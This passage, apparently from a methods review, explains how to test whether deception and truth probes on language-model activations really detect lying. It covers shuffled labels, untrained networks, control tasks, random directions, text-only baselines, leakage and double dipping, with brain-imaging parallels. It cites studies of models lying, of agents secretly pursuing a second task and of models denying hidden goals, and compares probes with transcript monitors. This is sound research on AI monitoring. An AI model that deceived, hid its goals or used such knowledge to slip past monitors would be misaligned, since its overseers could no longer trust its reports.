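Researchers usually test all the language models on the same prompts, so a lucky set of prompts can raise every model's score at once, which is mostly not a problem in brain-imaging studies of people. Applying the same label shuffle to every model keeps this shared luck in the null distribution, whereas shuffling separately for each model removes it and makes the distribution too narrow.

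A significant group average is also limited evidence, because it shows only that at least some people have the signal. The usual test in brain imaging compares the participants' mean accuracy with 50%. Allefeld and colleagues point out that a person's measured accuracy can fall below chance through bad luck, but their true accuracy can't, provided that the classifier is trained and tested on the same kind of data. A few people with a real signal are therefore enough to raise the true average above chance, because nobody's true accuracy is low enough to offset theirs. In simulations by Allefeld and colleagues, a significant mean even became more likely as people's brain patterns became less consistent with one another. The method of Stelzer and colleagues has the same limitation, because its null hypothesis is that nobody has any signal.

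Allefeld and colleagues propose estimating how common the signal is, starting from the lowest score in the group. Let $p$ be the probability that one model without a signal would score at least that high. If a share $\gamma$ of all models has the signal, the probability that $N$ randomly chosen models all score that high is at most

$$[(1-\gamma)\,p + \gamma]^N$$

because a model with the signal can't do better than reach that score every time. Setting this expression to 0.05 and solving for $\gamma$ gives a lower limit for the share, with 95% confidence:

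$$\gamma_0 = \frac{0.05^{1/N} - p}{1 - p}$$

For eight models, the weakest of which has a p-value of 0.05, the limit is 0.67, so the signal is present in at least two thirds of the population from which the eight were drawn. For four models the limit can't exceed 0.47, however high the scores, so at least five models are needed to show that most of the population has the signal. The calculation also assumes that the models are drawn independently from a wider population, which is clearly false for four sizes of one company's model tested on the same prompts.

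### What rejecting the null hypothesis establishes

*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) uses the null hypothesis that features and labels are independent. Rejecting it means that the activations are associated with the label, whatever the cause. In the Moon-landing data, a probe that only recognises the conspiracy theorist's system prompt could reach the lowest p-value the design allows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a highly significant result for a probe of film-review sentiment even on a network with random weights.

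In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) built probes for four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of Google models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main data set consists of factual questions with a system prompt that calls for either honest or deliberately false answers. The probes read the activations at the last token of the response, and all four had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Luck is not a plausible explanation for scores this high, but the probes could have achieved them by detecting the difference between the system prompts instead of deception.

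Kumar ruled out one alternative explanation, that the probes were only measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word. The correlation between that uncertainty and the probe scores was at most 0.454, and removing the uncertainty's influence lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

Changing the style of the text lowered the probes' scores much more. Kumar tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four, where they scored 0.979 and 0.983. The activations evidently still contained usable information when the style changed, but the original probes relied on something that did not carry over. A permutation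 test on the original data could not have revealed this, because every shuffle would have used text in the same neutral style.

Kumar also used permutations to examine how the models represent deception. Kumar trained linear classifiers on only the first few principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

| Gemma 3 model | AUROC, all activations | AUROC, first direction only | AUROC, first five directions |
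|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.908 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.981 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.938 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.990 |

Five directions were enough for good classification. Yet when Kumar compared the directions with a permutation null distribution, none was significant in the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. Kumar concludes that deception does not form a significant linear subspace and that the signal is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test alone.

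The two results would contradict each other if the test had compared AUROCs with those from shuffled labels, because even five honest and five deceptive answers, if independent, are enough to give a perfect score a p-value below 0.01. The test more likely measured the size of the difference along each direction, rather than how well the direction separates honest from deceptive answers. Suppose one activation is 100 or −100 depending on the topic, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether the answer is deceptive. With 400 answers, randomly shuffled labels would typically produce a difference of about 10 between the two class averages of the topic activation. The true difference in the deception activation is only 2, so it would look like noise by comparison, even though a probe that read only that activation would classify every answer correctly.

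A linear direction can therefore separate honest answers from deceptive ones even when no dimensions are significant, and Kumar's probes found such directions. Each of the five inputs is a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear classifier that combines them also uses a single direction. The low scores for one direction show only that the direction of greatest variation is not the one that separates the classes. Kumar's better evidence against a universal deception direction is that probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the new kind did not help.

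## Comparing with untrained networks, arbitrary labels and the text alone

Chance is usually the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise which of ten emotions a description expressed, and the best one was 63.6% accurate. A probe trained on shuffled labels, which tests whether chance could explain the result, reached 10.6%. A classifier that only counted words, which tests whether the text alone could explain it, reached 54.6%. Only nine points of the best probe's 53-point lead over the shuffled-label probe therefore clearly needed anything beyond the wording.

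| Baseline | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations have nothing to do with the labels |
| Network with random weights | Nothing the network learned in training helps the probe |
| Arbitrary labels tied to words or prompts | The probe recognises words or prompts and memorises their labels |
| Random directions | The probe's particular weights don't matter |
| Text-only classifier | The text gives away the answer just as well |

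### The dead salmon

The best-known false positive in brain imaging came from a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photo and rest periods, and 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

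The researchers deliberately made the mistake of ignoring the number of tests. At that threshold, 8,064 voxels of pure noise should produce about eight false positives. Standard processing also blurs the images, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like real activity. When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no voxels remained, even at a threshold of 0.25. In a longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported results without a correction.

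Someone who tries 80 layers and reports the best score without correcting for the search makes the same mistake. Untrained networks produce a different kind of false finding, which correcting for the search cannot remove.

### Networks with random weights

Méloux and colleagues, who took their title from the salmon, found that a probe for film-review sentiment beat guessing even on the activations of an untrained version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The salmon's active voxels were noise and would probably have differed in a second scan, but the signal in an untrained network is real. Even with random weights, the network gives each word its own arbitrary list of numbers, and traces of that list survive through the layers. Averaged over a sentence, the activations are roughly a scrambled word count, from which a probe can learn that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews.

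The remedy is to use probe scores from random networks as the null distribution, with the same p-value formula as for shuffled labels. Méloux and colleagues did this for 1,000 film-review sentences with 10-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 20 randomly reinitialised copies. For part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) in 500 sentences, probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

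The film-review result is weaker than it sounds. With 20 random networks, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer passes at the 5% level only if it outscores all 20. A layer that scores two standard deviations above the average random network would therefore fail 37% of the time, even though it would pass with a p-value of about 0.023 if it were compared with thousands of random networks. The trained network's advantage also tended to grow in later layers, which suggests that a larger test might have found a difference.

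The part-of-speech result has the opposite problem, because any of BERT's 12 layers could pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests would require at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

What the comparison tests also depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. In an experiment on place names, Méloux and colleagues kept a model's trained word embeddings, the numbers it assigns to each token before the first layer, and randomised only the later layers. That comparison tests what the trained layers add to the embeddings. An untrained network can't write sensible answers, so a researcher testing a deception probe has to feed the network the trained model's transcripts. If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score isn't evidence that it has found anything the model learned, let alone a belief or an intention.

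### Arbitrary labels

Similar accuracy on trained and untrained networks can also be misleading. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to tag parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on a version with untrained layers, which might suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about grammar.

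To check whether the two probes worked in the same way, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag. "Dog" might always be a preposition, whatever the sentence. They call predicting these tags a control task. A probe can beat chance on new sentences because "dog" has the same tag in the training and test sentences, but it has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. If they had shuffled the tags separately for each occurrence of a word, no probe could have beaten chance on new sentences. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

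| Activations and probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo layer 1, small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained version, yet the probe tags them just as well, so it presumably relies on something ELMo learned. In the last row, a small neural network replaces the linear probe. This added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the arbitrary ones, so the more complex probe's high score may depend much more on memorisation than the linear probe's does. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected its accuracy on the real tags.

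Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this reasoning. They argue that a probe that learns a task is no different from one that finds the answer encoded in the activations. They say probing should estimate how much information the activations carry, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, since much of knowing a language is memorised vocabulary. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

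The probing method proposed in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on arbitrary tags, although other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on arbitrary labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that words are easy to identify from the activations.

The dispute may matter less in practice than in principle. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to measure how much more information the activations give than a simple baseline such as the identity of the word. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), their measure and selectivity have very similar errors when both use the same loss function, so they should favour similar probes. The case for penalising memorisation is also stronger for deception than for grammar, because a probe that memorises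 which words are nouns can still label them correctly in new sentences, while one that memorises a link between a particular system prompt and lying is useless when the prompt changes.

Deception probes usually score whole answers, so their arbitrary labels should be assigned by whatever feature the probe might be detecting instead of deception. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) demonstrates this with probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert them elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by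 an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

A researcher could randomly label each persona in the role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues "honest" or "deceptive", whatever the persona says. If a probe scores 0.94 on the real labels and 0.93 on the random ones, recognising personas is enough to explain its success.

### Random directions

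A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers can compare it with random directions, which can be surprisingly hard to outperform.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had Llama 3.3 70B role-play honest and deceptive characters, and used the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of role as a lie detector. In one test, taken from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by language models, the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question. With 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers, a probe whose scores were pure noise would exceed an AUROC of 0.55 only 2.5% of the time, but 2.5% of random directions exceeded 0.926. One of the role-play detectors scored 0.912, which is far above 0.5 but within the range of random directions.

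Random directions do this well when the two classes are far apart. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the average honest and average deceptive activations, and $S$ the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an answer from the average of its own class. If activations are roughly normal and vary about equally in every direction, a random direction has an AUROC of approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,S}\right)$$

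where $z$ is a random draw from the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the proportion of that curve below a given value. The number of activations cancels out. If $\Delta$ is a tenth of $S$, 95% of random directions score between 0.44 and 0.56. If $\Delta$ equals $S$, the range is 0.08 to 0.92, and its upper end is close to what Al Zami and colleagues found.

For random directions, the range of AUROCs matters more than the average. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions to separate test prompts from ordinary chats and found AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The average was bound to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and both directions are equally likely. The individual scores also stayed close to 0.5, though this result rests on only ten random directions per layer.

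Random directions are a fair baseline for a detector built without examples like those in the test. They are too easy to beat for a probe fitted to such examples, because fitting searches the whole space for a good direction. Shuffling the labels and refitting accounts for that search. For the role-play detector, Al Zami and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline, which followed the same recipe with randomly chosen characters. Their detector scored 0.916 on a measure of transfer across several kinds of lie, while 97.5% of the random versions scored below 0.828, so the choice of characters evidently mattered there. On the hazardous questions, the detector again failed to stand out, because it scored below the corresponding limit of 0.938.

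### Classifiers that see only the text

The hazardous-question data has such a wide range because the lies and the honest answers use different words. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial therefore has a true positive rate of 0.899 and a false positive rate of 0.068. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its true positive rate and one minus its false positive rate, which here is 0.916. This rule uses no activations and scores slightly higher than the role-play detector.

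Usually the wording is less obvious, so researchers train a text classifier to find it. The standard version counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that occur in many texts (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this classifier and always choosing the larger class.

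The advantage of activation probes over word counts varies by task. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes beat word counts by only 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC for a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.97 using activations and 0.83 using word counts, which don't capture the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

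The gap is largest for probes that separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a text classifier based on word counts on statements comparing two numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It was 49% accurate, while published probes trained and tested on the same data reached 97%. Wording can't explain the probes' accuracy, but knowledge of Spanish can, since any competent language model could check the translations just by reading them. Outperforming the text classifier therefore shows that a probe draws on the model's knowledge, but not that it detects what the model is hiding.

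A text baseline also needs enough training data, because a probe can appear better just because the baseline had less. For toxic language, the word-count classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labelled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000. The baseline should also include the system prompt and the question, because the activations depend on them. Sentence embeddings can make a stronger baseline than word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) also used these embeddings, in which a separate language model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Its probes, which predicted what capabilities a user's request would require, beat both kinds of baseline on 220 requests with misleading wording.

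Text classifiers can also succeed for reasons unrelated to deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studied language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which some players must hide their roles from the others. Classifiers based on word counts could separate the deceptive side from the honest one. They were about as good, or better, at separating ordinary villagers from villagers with special roles, who are all on the same side. The classifiers had learned how different roles talk. A probe could be checked the same way, by fitting it to two groups that differ in role but not in honesty and seeing whether it does just as well.

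Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's can understate what activations add. Suppose the text alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, the activations alone give 0.85, and the two together give 0.97. The subtraction gives −0.05, yet the activations evidently contain something useful that the text classifier missed. *Conditional probing* (2021) solves this by giving the baseline information $B$ to both classifiers and the activations $h$ to only one:

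$$\text{added information} = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, h)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, and $H$ is the average log loss of the best classifier of the chosen type given those inputs.

### Language models that read the transcript

A language model that reads the transcript is a much stronger baseline than a word counter, because it can follow an argument and check facts. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, 2025) compared monitors that had access to a probe's token-by-token output with monitors that did not, and called the improvement the black-to-white performance boost. They found "weak but encouraging" boosts from existing deception probes. These boosts are more modest than AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 might suggest, and they are closer to what a developer who already monitors transcripts would gain from adding a probe.

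One reason for the small boost may be that the text in test data often already reveals the deception. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes from several lines of research that access to a model's internals helps less than hoped when the answer is already clear from the transcript. It adds that the Apollo probe's developers acknowledged that the deception in their own datasets is visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning.

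Larger probes have since done better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. In one set of scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor, which read the agent's actions. In another set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. On the agent where it was largest, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began. However, the monitors were not given the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, whereas an agent's activations depend on its whole context, so part of the probes' advantage may come from text that the monitors never saw.

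### What a claim about internal state needs

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a network's activations are a fixed function of its input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the full text does. At best they make that information easier to extract. This argument applies only to a single network with fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out deception that is hidden from the text. Two models with different weights can process the same words, and those words can be a lie for one model but not the other. The information missing from the text is then in the weights, and the activations can reveal it.

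The best test of a claim about internal state therefore keeps the text the same and varies whether it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with their two models that deny having the same hidden goal, and their probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Comparing the probe with random directions would still be useful, because two sets of weights can produce quite different activations from the same text for reasons unrelated to lying.

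Another useful baseline is to ask the model whether it lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe had found information that the transcript lacked, but the model's output probabilities were about as informative.

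Even when a model's answers are identical, a probe can separate lies from honest replies by detecting differences between the questions. Al Zami and colleagues collected 190 replies by Llama that all read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The role-play detectors scored at most 0.721, while random directions scored as high as 0.733. Another detector, built from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, scored 0.793. This is some evidence that the activations carry information about what the model knows, but the lies and the honest replies answered different questions. A text classifier could distinguish the two kinds of question used to build the detector 95% of the time, so the detector may partly track the topic or form of a question.

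A detector can be useful without passing any of these tests. If a developer only wants to catch deceptive answers, it doesn't matter whether the signal comes from a belief or a telltale phrase, as long as the signal persists in new situations. The relevant comparison is then with other monitors that cost the same to run. Probes can also act earlier than monitors that need finished text. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. But where the probes worked, they could flag a likely hallucination before the model had produced any output to assess.

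## Leakage between training and test examples

All the comparisons so far assume that the test examples are new to the probe. Leakage means that information about those examples reached the probe during training, so a high score may only show that it recognised familiar material. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields.

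| Route | Brain research | Probe research |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Many recordings of responses to one picture | One fact in several wordings |
| Repeated measures | Several scans of one person | Many tokens from one response |
| Shared session | Recordings made seconds or minutes apart | One prompt template or fine-tuned model behind many examples |
| Processing before the split | Choosing brain connections with everyone's data | Choosing or scaling activations with all the examples |

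Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, recommend setting the test data aside before transforming any data, which prevents leakage through processing. Related examples, such as scans of one patient, also have to stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease.

### Leakage added on purpose

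Rosenblatt and colleagues built an analysis without leakage, then introduced one kind of leakage at a time. They used four collections of brain scans from children and young adults, the smallest with about 400 to 600 participants and the largest with almost 8,000. For each person, they calculated how closely the activity of every pair of 268 brain regions rose and fell together, which gives 35,778 connections. A linear model predicted the person's age, reasoning score and attention problems from the 5% of connections most correlated with each. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values in the smallest collection, and how much each kind of leakage changed it.

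| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation without leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections chosen with everyone's data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives allowed in both sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Age, sex and head motion adjusted for with everyone's data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

(The adjustment left out age when age was the target.)

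Choosing the connections using data from all participants, including the test participants, made a useless model look moderately good. Many of the 35,778 connections correlate with attention problems by chance, and those that correlate across the whole sample tend to correlate among the test participants too. Chance correlations are weaker in larger samples, and this kind of leakage had the smallest effect in the largest dataset.

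Splitting relatives between training and test data hardly changed the results, but 471 of the 605 participants had no relatives in the data. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used 563 pairs of twins from the largest collection, splitting up the pairs raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. Probe data can be more like the twin data, or even the data with duplicates, because every item may be closely related to another. The effect is also unpredictable in small samples. With 100 participants from the largest collection, ignoring family ties changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25.

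Scaling is probably the least harmful source of leakage for probes, since it doesn't use the labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, standardised activations across the dataset before training, which is leakage if the dataset included the test examples. In the brain data, the closest comparison is a correction for differences between scanning sites, which changed the correlations by at most 0.01 when applied to everyone at once. But adjusting for age, sex and head motion doesn't use the labels either, and it lowered the correlations by up to 0.09. Calculating the scaling from the training examples alone takes no extra effort.

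### An EEG classifier that recognised the time

Leakage can also produce nearly all of a high score. Spampinato and colleagues used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record six people's brain activity while they looked at photographs of 40 kinds of object. They reported that a neural network could identify the kind of object from these recordings with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Each person saw all 50 photographs of one kind in a single 25-second block before moving on to the next kind. The researchers then divided the photographs at random, so every test photograph came from a block that also supplied training photographs. EEG signals drift slowly, and recordings made a few seconds apart look alike whatever is on the screen. A classifier could therefore label test photographs correctly by recognising which block each recording came from.

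Li, Johansen and colleagues showed in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* that this was happening. They got high accuracy from a single millisecond of signal taken at a random moment, which is hard to explain if the classifier was using the brain's response to a picture. They then retested the original data with one person held out at a time, so that no test block had contributed to training. *Confounds in the Data*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, reports the results alongside those for a newer network from the original team.

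| Classifier | Original split | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 94.7% | 2.7% |
| Linear classifier | 94.4% | 3.0% |
| Newer network (EEGChannelNet) | 65.0% | 2.6% |

These figures alone are not conclusive, because differences between people's brain signals might also make a classifier fail on a new person. Li and colleagues provided better evidence with new recordings, in which six people saw the same photographs in random order. A linear classifier trained and tested on the same person identified the kind of object only 2.5% to 3.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with block numbers, which now had nothing to do with the objects, its accuracy was at least 99.8% for all six people.

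Separate recordings of the same person aren't enough either if the order stays the same. For the one person Li and colleagues recorded with two different orders, the best accuracy across recordings was 32.9% with the same order and 6.7% with different orders. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues write in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that the EEG signal "encodes a clock".

The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that they had mistakenly used unfiltered signals, which let slow drift inflate the first result. After they filtered out the slow activity, their best network still reached 48.8% accuracy. They also tested their classifiers on recordings of the blank screens between blocks. Classifiers that relied on time should have assigned these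 recordings to the block before or after, but theirs did so only 4% to 9% of the time, when chance would give 5%. They attributed the near-perfect block recognition in Li and colleagues' data to the length of the sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about four minutes in the original study.

The blank-screen test is reasonable evidence that drift explains less of the filtered result. But the 48.8% still comes from the original split, in which every test photograph shares a block with training photographs. Filtering doesn't necessarily remove the problem, since one network could still identify the block in Li and colleagues' filtered recordings with 19% to 84% accuracy, depending on the person. When Palazzo and colleagues ran their own test with photographs in random order, their classifiers performed at chance on the correct labels. They argue that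 random order suppresses the brain's response to the images.

The EEG data do seem to contain a small real signal. The best classifier in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* was 7.0% accurate on data from one person who saw 40,000 photographs in random order. The original team has not conceded, and Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) called a later evaluation of their method unfair in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning*. Block designs have also caused problems in research on auditory attention. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*, found that neural networks were significantly worse at detecting which sound a listener was attending to when the data had no blocks.

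### The same routes in probe data

Tokens from one response share a label and have similar activations. If a researcher treats 100 responses of 50 tokens each as 5,000 examples and splits them at random, almost every response will have tokens in both the training and test sets, and a probe can score well by identifying which response a token came from. To check for this, the researcher can give each response a random label, train the probe on some of its tokens and test it on the others. If the score is high, leakage alone could explain the original result. Keeping all the tokens from a response in the same set prevents this leakage.

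No split can remove leakage when every example in the dataset shares a template, because every test set will contain that template too. The problem is worse if each class has its own shared element. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained one copy of each of five language models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then fitted probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The AUROC was above 0.9997 for four of the five models. Keeping all the examples from a question on the same side of the split lowered the scores by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at most. But splitting by question could not remove the difference between the copies, because the honest examples in every test set still came from one copy and the dishonest ones from the other.

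This is like scanning all the patients at one hospital and all the healthy volunteers at another, a case where Rosenblatt and colleagues expect leakage to have a large effect. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contain, though further analysis suggested that this trace was largely distinct from the honesty signal. More worryingly, the AUROC fell to near chance when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, a failure that the split by question had not revealed.

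Leakage can lower the score when related examples have opposite labels. Suppose a dataset contains 50 statements and their negations, and a probe has learned only which fact each sentence is about. If "Paris is in France" was in the training set with the label "true", the probe will call "Paris is not in France" true as well. With a random 80/20 split, a test sentence's counterpart is in the training set 81% of the time, and the probe gets all of those sentences wrong. If it guesses at random on the rest, it will be right only about 10% of the time overall.

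The same goes for a fact that appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to lie. Recognising the fact doesn't help the probe, but it can predict the label from the instruction. The system prompt reveals the label in the Moon-landing data. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that it also does so in the training data of several earlier lie detectors, where it is sometimes the only difference between the honest and deceptive examples. Splitting the data by fact leaves the same two instructions in both the training and test sets. To test whether the probe needs them, a researcher has to hold out instructions as well as facts.

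### Fifty facts in four wordings

Suppose a researcher has 25 true and 25 false claims and writes each in four ways, for 200 statements in all. A random split puts 160 in the training set and 40 in the test set. The chance that a given test statement has none of its other three wordings in the training set is

$$\frac{39}{199}\times\frac{38}{198}\times\frac{37}{197} \approx 0.007$$

99.3% of test statements are rewordings of statements in the training set. A probe that gives each test statement the label its claim had in training, and labels unfamiliar claims at random, would be 99.6% accurate without detecting truth at all. If the researcher instead puts all four wordings of 40 claims in the training set and all four wordings of the other ten in the test set, the same probe's expected accuracy is 50%.

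Real classifiers exploit such repetition. In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind used EEG recordings of people looking at 72 pictures, 72 times each, in random order. They sorted the pictures into 12 meaningless groups, each containing one picture from each of six real categories. With the same pictures in the training and test sets, six kinds of classifier predicted the group with 10.7% to 16.7% accuracy (chance was 8.3%), which they could only have done by learning individual pictures.

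Leakage has had a small measured effect on the scores of language-model probes so far. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations on 1,138 questions about 278 financial documents, and found that splitting by question instead of by document inflated the AUROC by up to 0.03, which is enough to change which of two similar probes looks better. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect errors in reasoning, found that keeping all variants of a problem together changed scores by no more than 0.003 across five models. Those probes were nearly perfect either way, so leakage had little room to raise their scores.

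When the data are split by fact, the 40 test statements may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. A probe would then need to get nine of the ten facts right to beat chance at the 5% level, which raises the threshold from 65% to 90%. Cross-validation can use all 50 facts for testing, as long as all the wordings of each fact stay in the same fold.

### New facts, topics and scenarios

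Whether a shared feature counts as leakage depends on the claim. For example, Rosenblatt and colleagues say researchers must test a model meant for new hospitals on a hospital that contributed no training data. A model meant only for the original hospitals doesn't need that test.

| Split | New in the test set | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Wordings | The probe recognises rewordings of facts it was trained on |
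| By fact | Facts | It works on new facts about the same topics |
| By topic | Topics and their facts | It works on new subject matter in the same kind of conversation |
| By scenario and fact | Situations and facts | It works when the model lies in a different setting |

Suppose the 50 claims cover five topics, and eight of the ten geography claims are false. A probe that labels every geography claim false will be correct on about 80% of new ones, so it can score well on a split by fact. It can't learn this shortcut if the training set contains no geography claims. With only five topics, though, the result may depend heavily on which one the researcher holds out.

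A scenario is the situation in which the model makes a claim, such as a quiz, a sales call or a job interview. Suppose a dataset has 200 statements, four for each of 50 facts, and every statement appears in each of five scenarios. Holding out the job interviews isn't enough to prevent leakage, because the same facts appear in the other four scenarios. The researcher can instead train on 40 facts in four scenarios (640 examples) and test on the other ten facts in the fifth (40 examples). The remaining 320 examples share either a fact or a scenario with the test set, so they go unused.

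Many published scores support only the narrower claims. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained and tested probes within each of ten deception datasets, using an 80/20 split, and got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. It treats these scores as the best a probe could do when the training data match the test. Performance can depend heavily on that match. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, beat two simpler methods by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out questions from the same set, but its average accuracy on eight other datasets was close to 50%.

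## Choosing the analysis with the data that judge it

Test examples can shape a result even when none of them are in the training set. For example, a researcher might fit a probe at each of 80 layers, score all 80 on the test set and report the best score. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls an analysis circular when its assumptions distort its results. The usual cause is double dipping, which means using the same data to select part of an analysis and to report how well that part does. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that double dipping works by recruiting noise. The selection favours whatever did well by chance in these particular data, and the researcher then counts that chance success as evidence.

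Choosing an analysis does no harm if the choice could not have affected the probe's score when the activations contain no information about deception. Using layer 22 because an earlier study used it on different data meets this condition.

### High accuracy from random numbers

Kassraian-Fard and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be. They generated 80 examples for each of two classes, each with 20,000 features drawn from the same normal distribution, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. They kept the features whose class averages differed by more than 0.10 and trained a linear classifier on them.

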